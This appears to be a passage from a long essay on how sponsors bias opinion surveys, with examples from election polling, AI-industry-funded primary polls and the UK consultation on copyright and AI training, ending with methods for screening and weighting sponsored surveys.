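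Campaigns chose to publish most of these polls, so it is hard to tell whether the polls were biased or the campaigns published only the favourable ones. Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential polls help separate the two explanations because his campaign had kept them private. An aide later gave the final figures for six states to a reporter, who published them in The New Republic's *The Internal Polls That Made Mitt Romney Think He'd Win*. In New Hampshire the campaign had Romney 3.5 points ahead, and he lost by 5.6. In Colorado he was 2.5 ahead and lost by 5.4. The Iowa poll was tied, and he lost by almost 6. The other three polls were much closer to the result. Silver Bulletin calculates that the six polls overstated Romney's margin by an average of almost 5 points.

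Selective release can't explain those 5 points. Romney's pollster, Neil Newhouse, blamed the forecast of who would vote, because the electorate was younger and less white than he had expected. That explains only part of the error, because Barack Obama also won among white voters in New Hampshire and Iowa. Silver Bulletin suggests that campaigns also err because they attract believers and because staff don't like giving the boss bad news. A campaign can also tolerate a consistent error, because if every state poll is 5 points too favourable, it will still send its candidate to roughly the right states.

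But six states is a small sample, and Newhouse said the campaign's polls were much closer to the result in most other swing states. Public polls also leaned towards Romney that year, but by less, so some of the 5 points was not due to who paid for the polling.

### Two AI-funded groups and one primary

In early 2026, two campaign groups with money from the AI industry released conflicting polls of the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat. They were fighting over Alex Bores, a state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act, which regulates large AI developers. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* explains that Public First Action, which is partly funded by Anthropic, was on the side supporting him. Leading the Future, whose funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had spent $1.95 million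 through its network on ads attacking him.

Each group wanted to show that its spending was working and published a poll as evidence. A rival candidate, George Conway, also published one. The table compares these polls with a later university poll and the election result.

| Who paid for the poll | When | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | Late February | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% | 30% |
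| Leading the Future | Late February | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% | 36% |
| Conway's campaign | Late February to 2 March | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% | 33% |
| No campaign (university poll) | Mid-May | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% | 32% |
| Election result | 23 June | 34.9% | 38.9% | 10.9% | 6.1% | |

Conway's own poll gave him 3 points more than either of the other two polls did, as Franklin would have predicted. But GQR (2026) interviewed only 500 people for Conway's poll, so the difference could easily be chance.

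The 9-point gap in support for Bores is harder to attribute to chance. Public First Action's pollster questioned 608 voters and Leading the Future's questioned 300. With random samples of those sizes, 9 points would be nearly four times the standard error of the difference. Age doesn't explain the gap either. Public Policy Polling's *New York CD 12 Survey Results* (2026), the poll for Public First Action, shows Bores with 31% of voters aged 45 or under and 10% of those over 65. An older sample would lower his support, but more than 90% of respondents would have to be over 65 to bring it down to 11%.

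The two groups' poll results differed even more for Micah Lasher, even though he wasn't the target of their fight. The answer choices may explain part of the gap. Public Policy Polling asked voters what they thought of each of four candidates, then immediately offered only those four names as choices. That probably helped Lasher, since 66% had no opinion of him. Leading the Future's pollster offered a longer list. West Side Spirit's *Undecided Voters Hold Key in Crowded Race for Nadler Seat in Congress* (2026) notes that the list included several people who had already withdrawn, and 11% of voters chose someone outside the main four.

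A couple of weeks later, Hart Research Associates' *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026) had Bores at 19%, close to Public First Action's figure, and Jack Schlossberg at 22%, close to Leading the Future's. So each group may have been about right on one candidate and wrong on another.

Lasher won in June, four points ahead of Bores, as OPB's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (2026) reported. Public First Action's poll had the eventual top two in front, though in the wrong order, and after removing undecided voters it was closer to the result than Leading the Future's for all four candidates. But nearly four months passed between the polls and the vote. Emerson College Polling's May poll (2026) suggests that Schlossberg's support had roughly halved since February, which even a perfectly accurate February poll would have missed. The result therefore can't settle which group had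 the better poll at the time, let alone how far each sponsor leaned.

### The best of four honest polls

A sponsor can mislead the public by choosing which honest polls to publish. Suppose that true support for a policy is 50% and an organisation commissions four polls with random samples and a fair question. Each poll has about 280 respondents, which gives a standard error of about 3 points. Ranked from lowest to highest, the four results will on average be 46.9%, 49.1%, 50.9% and 53.1%. If the organisation publishes only the highest, its figure will be about 3 points too high on average, even though each pollster did the job properly.

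In general, if an organisation publishes the best of *k* polls of equal size, the average overstatement is

$$m_k\times\text{standard error}$$

where *m*ₖ is the average highest value among *k* random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For four polls it is 1.03.

| Number of polls the sponsor chooses from | Average overstatement, 280 respondents each | Average overstatement, 1,000 respondents each |
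|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 4 | 3.1 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points | 2.4 points |
| 20 | 5.6 points | 3.0 points |

The 3.1 is very close to Franklin's 2.9, but the match doesn't show that campaigns hide three polls out of four. Romney's polls leaned without selective release, and other combinations of causes would produce the same number. HuffPost treats selective release as a likely major factor but not the only one.

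An organisation with only one poll can do something similar by withholding a disappointing result. If true support is 50%, the standard error is 3 points and the organisation publishes only results above 50%, the published results will average 52.4%. The pollster's good reputation offers little protection against this. Good Morning America points out that the campaign owns the data and releases the findings, so the polling firm doesn't decide whether to publish them.

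Few trade associations will pay for twenty polls of 1,000 people to gain 3 points. Choosing which figures to publish from a single poll is cheaper and can shift the result much more. In the Hart survey, Schlossberg led Bores by 22% to 19% among all voters, and by 26% to 25% among those familiar with at least two of the major candidates. Among voters familiar with all four, Bores led with 38% to Lasher's 24% and Schlossberg's 16%. A supporter of Bores could have published only that last set of figures, all of them correct, perhaps with a remark about informed voters.

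The same applies to question wording. If results from four reasonable wordings have a standard deviation of 8 points, the one most favorable to the sponsor will be, on average, about 8 points above their mean. These figures are invented, but differences between wordings are often larger than sampling error, and they don't shrink when the sponsor interviews more people.

Sponsors can also adjust the data until they get a better figure. Washington Monthly describes a poll for David Crowley, a candidate for governor of Wisconsin in 2026, that had him losing by nearly 20 points. His pollster asked again after giving respondents some information about him and his opponent, then increased the share of older voters to match the 2022 electorate. The result was a tie. Crowley's campaign published both figures, which is unusual, so readers could see how much adjustment the tie had required.

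Issue groups have fewer reasons to be careful in public. Loomis (2003), in *From Hootie to Harry (and Louise)*, observes that they want accurate data when planning their own tactics but are more tempted to manipulate as the audience widens. His example is a poll for American road builders, in which 64% supported a two-cent rise in the petrol tax and 34% opposed it. Respondents had first answered 20 questions that encouraged them to connect highways with national security and the economy. The polling firm put a ten-page report on its website but left out some of the question wording. Loomis asks whether the road builders would have released the results if most respondents had opposed the tax, but he offers no evidence on that, and there may not be any.

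Some interest groups publish much more. AARP (2026) surveyed 416 Democrats aged 50 or over in the same Manhattan district and released an annotated questionnaire with the dates, the polling organisation, the weighting and the number of people interviewed by each method. Readers can judge whether the questions were fair. They can't tell whether AARP would have published the results regardless of the outcome, unless it had committed to do so before the interviews began.

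### When respondents know who is asking

People might also change their answers to please or annoy the sponsor, or refuse to take part once they learn who it is. Either would make the results lean even before the sponsor chose which ones to publish.

Partisan sponsorship had only minor effects in the three political survey experiments reported in *The Impact of Partisan Sponsorship on Political Surveys* (Tourangeau, Presser and Sun, 2014). All three varied whether the survey identified a partisan sponsor, and one also varied which sponsor it was. The researchers had expected dramatic effects, and had chosen partisan sponsors because these seemed the most likely to produce large ones.

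*Should We Worry About Sponsorship-Induced Bias in Online Political Science Surveys?* (2019) compared surveys run under a university's name with surveys run under a marketing firm's. The sponsor made no detectable difference to careless answers, answers that matched what the sponsor might want to hear, or answers that made the respondent look good. This held whether or not people had much experience of online surveys. The study is weaker evidence about interest groups, because neither sponsor had an obvious stake in the answers.

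Any lean in a commissioned public poll is more likely to come from what the sponsor asks and what it publishes than from the sponsor's name, which respondents often don't know.

The experiments didn't test how people answer a survey from a group they belong to. A stranger who hears that a political party paid for a poll may not care, but a novelist who gets an email from her own Guild knows its position on AI and may have joined because of it. A union could test the effect by having a polling firm survey a random half of its members without mentioning the union, surveying the other half under its own name, and comparing the answers. If the two halves agreed, the union would have a good reply to anyone who accused its members of saying what it wanted to hear.

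### What polls on ballot measures get wrong

Surveys about AI mostly ask about policies rather than candidates, so their closest equivalent in elections is the ballot measure, a proposed law that voters in an American state accept or reject directly. The political scientist Dan Hopkins, writing in The American Prospect, compared 438 published survey questions about ballot measures with the results between 2003 and 2010. On average, the polls missed by 7.8 points. In more than a quarter of cases, they missed by more than 10 points, enough to erase a lead of 56% to 36%.

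Sampling error can't explain this. Chance alone would make a poll of 600 people on an evenly split question miss by only about 1.6 points on average. Voters may have changed their minds during the campaign, or the people who voted may have differed from those who answered the polls.

Hopkins counted misses in both directions and did not separate polls by who had paid for them, so the 7.8 points show how uncertain a result is, not how far sponsors lean. That uncertainty matters when calculating a survey's weight. Franklin's 3 points, by contrast, have a direction, so an analyst can subtract them from a sponsor's result.

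Polls did tend to err in one direction on some topics. Compared with measures on other issues, bans on same-sex marriage did 8.3 points better in the vote than the polls predicted. Polls also underestimated support for restricting immigration and for relaxing marijuana laws. Hopkins suggests people were reluctant to admit these views to an interviewer. Most other topics, including education and tax cuts, showed no large bias either way.

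Another possible cause is that voters become more cautious when a change is real. Robinson, Warshaw and Sides, in *Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates?*, tested for this preference for the status quo in two sets of experiments. In 2020, about 3,000 people answered questions on health care and paid family leave. Some were asked whether they supported a government-run health system, and others whether they supported changing from the current system to a government-run one. Other versions offered a choice between the reform and an alternative, with or without a reminder of the current system. In 2022, about 6,000 people answered questions on Medicaid, abortion, gun checks and marijuana. The questions used ordinary wording, added a reminder of the status quo, or used the language of a ballot measure.

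Robinson and colleagues conclude that a preference for the status quo probably explains some but not all of the gap between polls and votes. The effect did not always go in the direction they expected.

In most places, a law requiring AI companies to ask before training on people's work would be a change, so a survey question that doesn't mention current practice may well overstate how many people would vote for it. A writers' union would benefit from the overstatement even if it had copied the question word for word from a university. Comparing the two surveys would show no sponsor lean, because both would contain the same error.

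It helps to write the parts out separately:

$$\text{published result}=\text{true figure}+\text{shared error}+\text{sponsor lean}+\text{chance}$$

The gap between a sponsored poll and the vote is the sum of the last three terms. Comparing the poll with independent polls of the same race removes the error they share, leaving the sponsor's part and some chance. If Romney's polls were 5 points too favourable and the public ones were 2 points too favourable (an invented figure), his campaign would be responsible for about 3 points.

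The error that polls share can be large. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) calculated that polls in the last two weeks of the 2020 presidential campaign misjudged the lead by an average of 4.5 points nationally and 5.1 points in the states. Most of these errors favoured Joe Biden.

Sponsored polls may also influence independent ones. In Michigan's 2026 Senate primary, polls from Abdul El-Sayed's side had him ahead by double digits, and several late independent polls agreed. He won by one point. Washington Monthly suggests that independent pollsters may have been afraid to contradict the earlier results, and so made similar guesses about who would vote. If that is right, comparing the sponsored polls with the independent ones would have made the sponsored polls look accurate even though they were the source of the error.

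### Questions that no vote checks

*Polling Results* (Honan, 2026), a memo for a group concerned with the future of Penn Station, reports on an April 2026 poll of voters in the same Manhattan district. Lasher led the primary with 28%. The poll also found that 51% of voters favoured moving the Madison Square Garden arena and building a new station "from the ground up with a large public park", while 31% preferred to leave the arena where it was.

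Lasher won the election two months later, as the first result had suggested. This is mildly reassuring about the second result, because the same people answered both questions and the sample can't have been hopelessly unrepresentative. But the second question offered a park only with the new station, and the election couldn't show how many people would have wanted the station without the park.

As with the park, almost none of the questions about AI values, such as whether a chatbot may imitate a living illustrator, will go to a vote. An analyst might use the 3 points from elections as a rough guess at the sponsor's lean, but that is probably too low. Pollsters ask about voting in much the same words everywhere, so a sponsor has little to adjust. In the November 2025 polls on state AI laws, by contrast, the opposite majorities came mostly from differences in the questions. A campaign that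 publishes an absurd poll also looks foolish within weeks, while a trade association may cite an equally absurd result on copyright for years. Nobody has measured how much larger the lean is on such questions.

For people who form an opinion only when asked, there may be no true figure to measure a survey's lean against. An analyst can at most compare the sponsored survey with one that has a different sponsor and different wording. The difference between their results is real, but calling it the sponsor's lean assumes that the other survey asked the question properly.

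## Whether a survey reports public opinion or the claims of those affected

Whether a sponsor surveyed the right people depends on what the survey is meant to be evidence of. A national poll and a survey of illustrators may give opposite results on the same rule, and both may be accurate.

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the British government held an open consultation on copyright and AI. It wanted to let AI developers train on copyright works unless the owner opted out, but only 3% of people who responded through the online form chose that option. TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* reported that "just 3% of the public" agreed with the government. A year later, Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) described a poll from the CCIA, a trade group of technology companies. In that poll, supporters of letting AI models learn from online content outnumbered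 opponents by 14 percentage points, and by 37 points among people who use AI.

Wording may explain some of the gap, but the two figures also describe different people. Most replies to the consultation came from creators and creative businesses, so TechRadar was wrong to call them the public. That alone was no reason for the government to ignore them, because people who write books may have a stronger claim than a random sample of adults to be heard about who trains AI on those books.

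### The claim of the people most affected

Suppose an AI company wants to know whether its image generator should imitate living illustrators, and professional illustrators make up 0.1% of adults. A random sample of 1,000 adults will include one illustrator on average and has a 37% chance of including none.

A polling firm can partly fix this by recruiting 400 extra illustrators and reporting their answers separately, but it has to weight them back down to 0.1% of the total in the national figure. If every illustrator opposed the rule, their opposition would lower national support by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so even a flawless poll's national figure would barely reflect illustrators' views on a question about them.

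One reason to object is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* applies a similar idea to AI by counting everyone a system affects as a stakeholder, whether or not they have money at risk. It accepts that advocacy groups may represent people who lack the technical knowledge to take part themselves, and that a group's preferences may deserve more weight at one stage of development than at another. Illustrators, for instance, would have a strong claim to a say over which images a developer collects, but no special claim over the length of a chatbot's answers.

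The principle supports hearing from an illustrators' union, but it doesn't give illustrators the right to be the only people heard. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which in turn depends on who takes part in deciding. Avoiding this circle, he argued, requires including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to including everybody. For example, a charity that can't afford to hire an illustrator also has an interest in the image generator.

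A union needs the stronger claim that people should have a say in proportion to what they have at stake. If a group makes up a share *s* of the population, and each member's stake counts as *k* times that of anyone else, then

$$\text{group's share of the total weight}=\frac{ks}{ks+(1-s)}$$

With *s* at 0.1% and *k* at 100, illustrators would have about 9% of the weight. They would need a *k* of 999 to have half. Illustrators could therefore count for far more than they do in a public poll and still be outvoted by a large majority of everyone else. A survey cannot determine *k*, because *k* is a moral judgement about how much a lost commission matters compared with a cheaper picture.

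A large stake in a question can make someone a poor judge of it, which is a good reason to deny the affected group the final decision. Rent control affects landlords more than most people, for example, and few of us would let landlords settle it. But a large stake is a weaker reason to ignore what the group says, because people close to a problem often know things that others don't. In the consultation, the Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents creators' organisations, explained that opting out large volumes of work would be "impossible" for individuals. Other respondents asked what would happen if one co-author opted out and another did not. These points would matter even if only one person had made them, and a poll of the general public would probably have missed them.

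### Interests that nobody organises

Many affected people have no union to run a survey for them. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When an association wins a better law, everyone in the trade benefits, including those who never paid a subscription, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. A few large firms can still organize, because each gains enough to justify the effort. A large, scattered group usually can't, unless its association also offers something only members receive.

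A licensing rule might earn 20,000 illustrators £1,000 a year each, or £20 million, and cost 30 million users of AI tools £1 a year each, or £30 million. The users would lose more in total, but none of them would spend an evening answering a consultation to save £1. The illustrators would answer, and anyone who judged public opinion from the replies would conclude that almost nobody minds the cost.

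The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly says that researchers, cultural heritage organisations and other users of AI responded to its consultation, but may not reflect the full variety of sectors that use it. Future users are even harder to reach. A child who will learn chemistry from a chatbot in 2035 has an interest in what developers may train on today, but cannot answer a survey about it. Someone who will be trying to earn a living as a novelist by then cannot answer one either, so the people left out are not all on one side.

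Olson's argument gives a developer less reason to discount a writers' union than to discount AI companies. Writers are numerous and mostly have small sums at stake, so Olson would expect them to find it hard to organise, though he thought members-only benefits, such as the Authors Guild's legal help, could make up for this. AI companies fit his description of a well-organised interest much better, since there are few of them and each has billions at stake. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all answered the consultation in their own names, and Anthropic supported a broad exception to copyright with no opt-out. A developer that discounted every organised interest except its own would make the input it considers more lopsided.

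The total in the example does not settle the question either. Losing £1 hardly matters to anybody, whereas £1,000 may decide whether an illustrator stays in the profession, so a fair-minded person might favour the rule even though it costs more than it earns. Still, the users' silence does not show that they agree. A developer who suspects that a group is missing can ask it, as the CCIA did when it polled AI users, though the CCIA's own members would gain from the answer it got.

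### Consent as a right

So far a writer's view has been something to weigh against other people's. But when the question is whether a company may use her own book, there is a case for treating the decision as hers. Similarly, a man who wants to borrow his neighbour's car needs the neighbour's permission, even if 70% of the street is in favour.

Copyright works partly like this. Under British law, anyone who wants to copy a work needs permission from its author, or from whoever has acquired the rights from her, unless the law makes an exception. A majority of the public cannot give that permission on a writer's behalf, however large or well sampled it is.

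A majority of writers cannot give permission for the rest. In the ALCS survey, 5% of writers, or nearly 700 people, did not want to be part of a compensation scheme, and the 81% who wanted to join have no authority to sign for them. The survey has even less bearing on whether a writer who never joined ALCS has given permission. A majority cannot refuse for others either. If a union found that 90% of its members rejected every licence, a non-member who wanted the fee could still accept it.

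A survey can still show that a company should not assume consent. If 91% of writers say that developers should ask first, a developer who treats silence as agreement is ignoring good evidence about what the silent writers would probably say. Even if 91% said they were happy for anyone to train on their books, the developer would still have to ask, though it would have reason to expect a yes.

The most important limit on this argument is that the law sets the scope of the right. British copyright started with a statute of 1710, and it now has exceptions for quotation, news reporting, teaching and libraries. Since 2014 it has also let researchers mine texts for non-commercial purposes without asking each author. Parliament could create another exception for AI training, and public opinion is clearly relevant to whether it should. International treaties allow such exceptions only in special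 cases that do not interfere with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the rightholder's legitimate interests. Someone who believes that authors have a moral right over their work, whatever the statute says, will think that Parliament could still wrong them. For everyone else, a public poll is evidence about what the law should be, but not about whether any particular writer has agreed.

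Getting permission from every rights holder is also difficult in practice, because a large model may need billions of works, and a single pop song can involve a composer, a lyricist, performers and a producer, each with their own rights. One way round this is a compulsory licence, which an Indian government working paper proposed in December 2025. Developers could train on anything they had lawfully accessed, and authors could not refuse but would have a right to payment, which collecting societies would distribute. Surveys of authors would be very useful in designing such a scheme, for instance in deciding how to divide the money, but only the legislature would have the authority to impose it on people who had said no.

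Legal permission can also come from someone other than the writer. A publisher may hold the rights to a novel. Reddit users grant the platform a licence when they sign up, and Reddit has made deals that let Google and OpenAI train on their posts. These companies may have all the permission the law requires, yet a survey might find that most novelists or Reddit users object. That finding seems worth knowing because it would show that formal consent was a poor guide to what people wanted.

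Many of the questions developers put to the public involve no right of this kind. Copyright protects the expression in a work, not its ideas or methods, so a chatbot that writes in the general manner of a living novelist will often break no law. The novelist still has an interest in whether it does so, but she has no veto, so someone has to decide how much weight her answer deserves.

### What the British government did with 11,520 replies

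The UK government's consultation on copyright and AI is a rare case in which outsiders can follow organised input from arrival to decision. The *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) counted only the preferences of people who used the online form. The March 2026 report added preferences stated by email.

| Option | Online form only | With emails added |
|---|---|---|
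| Require licences in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| Leave the law as it is | 7% | 10% |
| Allow training unless the owner opts out (the government's preference) | 3% | 3% |
| Allow training with no opt-out | 0.5% | "Very low" |

More than 3,000 of the replies copied or adapted templates that campaigning organisations and individuals had circulated, and officials recorded each as a separate response. The copying made little difference to the majority. Even if all 3,000 backed licences in all cases, removing them would lower support from 81% to about 74%. Selection bias is a much bigger problem because it also affects the replies that people wrote themselves.

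It is also unclear whether a template reply should count for less. An illustrator may send one because a lawyer at her association has put the point better than she could, much as people vote for manifestos they didn't write. Or she may have clicked a link without reading it, and officials can't tell which. 3,000 template letters can count as objections from up to 3,000 people, but their arguments count only about as much as one letter per template.

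After the government promised that a human would read every reply without using AI, the Intellectual Property Office assigned about 80 officials and analysts to the job. They recorded the themes in each answer as well as the preferred option, and noted which views tended to go together. Many of the 81% who wanted licences in all cases were content with existing copyright law and mainly wanted better enforcement, especially a duty on developers to reveal what they had trained on. Most of the 10% who chose to leave the law alone also thought that developers should have to get permission, so the two groups largely wanted the same thing, which the percentages alone don't show.

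The government also found that most creative respondents wanted licences in all cases and strongly opposed the opt-out plan, while most technology respondents favoured one of the two exceptions. The progress statement gives no percentages for either sector and attributes the overall result partly to the large number of creators who replied.

Reporting by sector stops the larger group from winning simply by being larger. Group-aware consensus, the measure Anthropic used in its experiment with a public constitution, goes further by multiplying the levels of support in each group. Suppose that 95% of creative respondents and 25% of technology respondents wanted licences in all cases, while 2% of creative respondents and 50% of technology respondents wanted the opt-out. These invented figures would give licences a score of 0.24 and the opt-out a score of 0.01, both far below the 0.723 that a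 statement needed in that experiment, so neither would pass. A general commitment to label AI-generated content might pass, since the government found relative consensus on that.

The actual decision was fairly similar. In March 2026 the government announced that it no longer preferred the opt-out, and it declined to pursue the broad exception. It didn't adopt the most popular option either. It said there was no consensus on how to meet its aims, promised to gather more evidence, and proposed to work with industry on labelling and on best practice for disclosing training data.

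Although 81% of respondents formally failed to get what they asked for, they got a good part of it. Many of them were satisfied with the law and mainly wanted to prevent a new exception, so a decision to change nothing was closer to their position than to anyone else's. They did not get the disclosure duty, however. The largest AI firms also told the government that they train their models outside the UK, usually in the United States, so keeping British law unchanged protects British authors less than the result suggests.

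It is hard to judge how much of this the consultation caused. The opt-out plan had critics on both sides. Several AI developers expected so many owners to opt out that the exception would be useless, and OpenAI feared that it would have to repeat its legal checks for each training run. The government also cited court cases abroad and gaps in the economic evidence. *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, credits a "well-coordinated campaign" by prominent rightholders, who were also pressing ministers outside the consultation while Parliament debated a related bill. The government might well have made the same decision if only 60% of replies had favoured licences.

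My best reading of the outcome would be that of an effective objection, which could stop a proposal but not enact an alternative.

The replies were strong evidence that the people the opt-out would burden rejected it, but weak evidence of how many people in the country wanted compulsory licensing instead.

The objection has not yet led to anything more. In *Protect creators' rights*, a petition to Parliament with over 10,000 signatures, Phelan asked for a legal duty to disclose training data. The government replied in August 2026 that it was still considering what role greater transparency could play. In October, the chair of the House of Commons committee that covers culture and digital policy complained in a letter, *AI and copyright* (2026), that the government had not yet said what regulation it intended.

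### Whether the people who build AI see it differently

British ministers wanted both a strong AI industry and strong creative industries, so they had some reason to take each side seriously. But an AI company weighing a writers' survey is itself one of the sides.

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked 76 AI practitioners from universities and industry and 212 members of the public whether companies should be able to train models on publicly available data without explicit informed consent. Among the public, 90% were against this and 4% were in favour, compared with 64% and 31% of practitioners. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may find licensing slow and expensive, and point out that faster development could also help their pay and careers.

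The gap is probably smaller than this. Loakman and Lin recruited volunteers through university email lists, social media, industry contacts and a survey-exchange site, and 30% of their "public" worked in technology outside AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough check from a much larger survey, which emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers and received 4,260 replies that were analysed, a response rate of about 4%. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 25% of the industry researchers in that survey would let companies train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academic researchers sided with the public, and were even more likely to say that companies should need explicit permission.

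The two surveys report similar figures for practitioners (31% and 25%) but different ones for the public (4% and 20%). Different wording may explain some of that difference, but Loakman and Lin's volunteers may also have been unusually hostile to AI. In that case, most of the 27-point gap they found between practitioners and the public reflects who answered.

Their question also mixes public opinion with the claims of those affected. It gave social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos as examples of publicly available data, so anyone who has posted online could be answering about their own material. The 90% therefore combines what people think the rule should be with what they want for themselves. It can't show how the public would weigh a novelist's wishes against its own interest in better AI tools.

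O'Donovan and colleagues expected researchers' views to differ markedly from the public's, but the two groups mostly agreed about harms. Researchers and the British public picked the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The groups differed far more about benefits. Only 9% of researchers thought that the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers said that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, while 36% of the public did not believe it would. The comparison is loose because the researchers worked in 92 countries, but it suggests that people who build AI recognise the problem of consent and see more benefits to weigh against it.

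A developer's staff could therefore agree with a union about the harm and still sincerely give its survey little weight, because they expect the model to do so much good. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* argues that the weights given to different groups should be decided democratically, so that developers cannot override public input with technical arguments. Developers don't have to accept that proposal, but one that chooses the weights itself can at least publish them, along with its reasons, before it knows which side they will favour.

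## How to screen a survey and calculate its weight

To publish its weights in advance, a developer needs a procedure that treats every sponsor alike. One such procedure first screens surveys to establish what each one measured and to exclude any that nobody can interpret. It then uses a formula to convert the remaining doubts about each survey into a weight. The weight reflects how accurately the survey estimates a particular group's views. How much those views should count is a separate moral judgement.

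### What to ask the sponsor for

An analyst should find out who paid for a survey before looking at its percentages. PoliticsHome's *The cost of concealment* (2026), an opinion piece, describes three polls for the party Reform UK that appeared in the Times and the Telegraph with no mention of the party. Nobody had suggested that the polls were inaccurate, but readers had no reason to check them for bias. The British Polling Council requires its member firms to name the client. Its *Statement concerning private polls* explains that the name may matter to readers if the client "campaigns on one side of an issue".

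The next step is to read the full questionnaire. Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), an American standard for pollsters, researchers should publish the exact wording behind any result they report, along with earlier material that might have influenced the answers. In the November 2025 polls on state AI laws, for instance, the three questions about foreign competition appeared only in TechNet's full questionnaire. If a sponsor won't release the wording, its survey should get no weight, because nobody can tell what the respondents agreed to.

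Academic papers also leave out details about their surveys. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 academic papers that used public surveys about AI. Ten did not report where the participants came from, 15 did not disclose their funding, only nine included materials such as the questionnaire, and 38 did not report testing their materials beforehand. So missing details are poor evidence of bad faith, and independent surveys need the same screening as a union's.

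The analyst also needs to know which population the survey describes and how the sponsor reached it. The AAPOR code requires researchers to state whether people had a known chance of selection from a known list or were volunteers, and whether they were paid. For a member survey, it also matters whether non-members could answer. Under the code, researchers can't report an ordinary margin of error for a survey of volunteers. They must either explain the statistical model behind any measure of precision or say that they provide none. An unexplained "plus or minus 2%" on a volunteer survey is therefore a small warning sign.

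The code gives researchers 30 days from a request to supply the figures needed to calculate the response rate, so somebody has to ask. A low rate alone is not a reason to reject a survey. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, notes that average response rates fell from 36% in 1998 to 9% in 2012, but it found no consistent trend in the bias of election polls over roughly the same period. As Meng's formula implies, how much a low rate distorts the results depends on whether people's views affected their decision to answer. A union can get a hint of this by comparing members who replied at once with those who replied only after two reminders. If the late repliers were less supportive, the members who never replied probably are too.

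Selective release is harder to check. The British Polling Council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* lets clients who publish some findings from a private poll keep others confidential, unless they are on the same topics as the published ones. The polling firm must also release any findings that cast doubt on what the client published. These rules can work. In 2021, after a minister quoted one finding from a government survey, the council wrote to the department, which then released the other questions on the subject.

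The British Polling Council's *Minutes of the Annual General Meeting 2025* (2025) record that some members were unhappy with the rule. One argued that it might discourage clients from testing their messages and suggested limiting it to questions asked before the published ones. Another raised the risk of clients "lying by omission". The narrower rule would reveal whether earlier questions had primed respondents, but a trade association could still hide an awkward answer to a later question.

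These rules bind only polling firms that have joined the council, so they don't cover a union that emails its members an online form. A developer could set its own condition and consider a survey only if the sponsor filed the questionnaire before fieldwork began and released the answers to every question afterwards.

The analyst should also check whether the survey offered a "don't know" option. If it didn't, as in the TechNet poll, people with no view may have inflated the numbers for either side. She can keep the survey but should be much less sure of the result.

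### Duplicate, machine-written and invented answers

One person can fill in an open web form repeatedly, but a union can prevent most duplicates by sending each member a personal link. Careless and fraudulent answers are harder to remove. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reports a test of three methods on 11,114 American adults whom Pew Research Center had surveyed online: trap questions, an automated screening system, and matching respondents to voter records. Removing the suspect respondents generally improved the data, but no single method reliably solved the problem.

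Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study of responses from 13 survey companies. Text probably not written by a human appeared in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the companies, but in around 16% of 400 responses from the other. If programs that agreed with everything produced 16% of the answers, a policy with 50% support among the real respondents would appear to have 58%. The survey company Prolific funded the study and created the detection tool, so this research also has an interested sponsor.

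Using AI doesn't always make an answer fake. An illustrator who asks a chatbot to tidy up her complaint still holds the view it expresses. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, cites a study in which 34% of online participants said they had used AI to help express themselves in open-ended answers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends giving participants explicit instructions about AI, asking whether they used it, recording their keystrokes, and including open-ended questions that check attention. Preventing people from copying and pasting lowered data quality on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk.

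Pollsters occasionally invent whole surveys. *Synthetic everything is warping America* (Rothschild, 2026) reported in August that a polling firm had confessed to faking results in two prominent races. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted in October to fabricating data, after major poll aggregators, including The New York Times, had picked up its numbers. Wedgewood had shared its raw data five days earlier with another aggregator, FiftyPlusOne, which investigated the data and asked the firm to comment. A developer should likewise ask for each respondent's answers with the names removed. AAPOR expects its members to share such data, though they may withhold it for up to a year.

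### Split-ballot tests

Reading a questionnaire can show that a question is biased, but not how much the bias changed the answers. A split-ballot test, a simpler version of the Norwegian experiment on assisted dying, can measure this. The pollster randomly splits the sample in half and gives each half a wording that favours a different side. The gap between the results measures how sensitive the answers are to wording.

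Suppose that one half of a sample of illustrators reads "Should AI companies have to ask illustrators before imitating their styles?" and 74% say yes. The other half reads "Should illustrators be able to block AI tools from making pictures in their styles?" and 66% say yes. With *n* people in each half, the 95% margin of error for the gap is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

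With 1,000 people in each half, the gap is 8 points, plus or minus 4. With 200 in each half, the margin would be about 9 points, so the test could not rule out that the wording made no difference.

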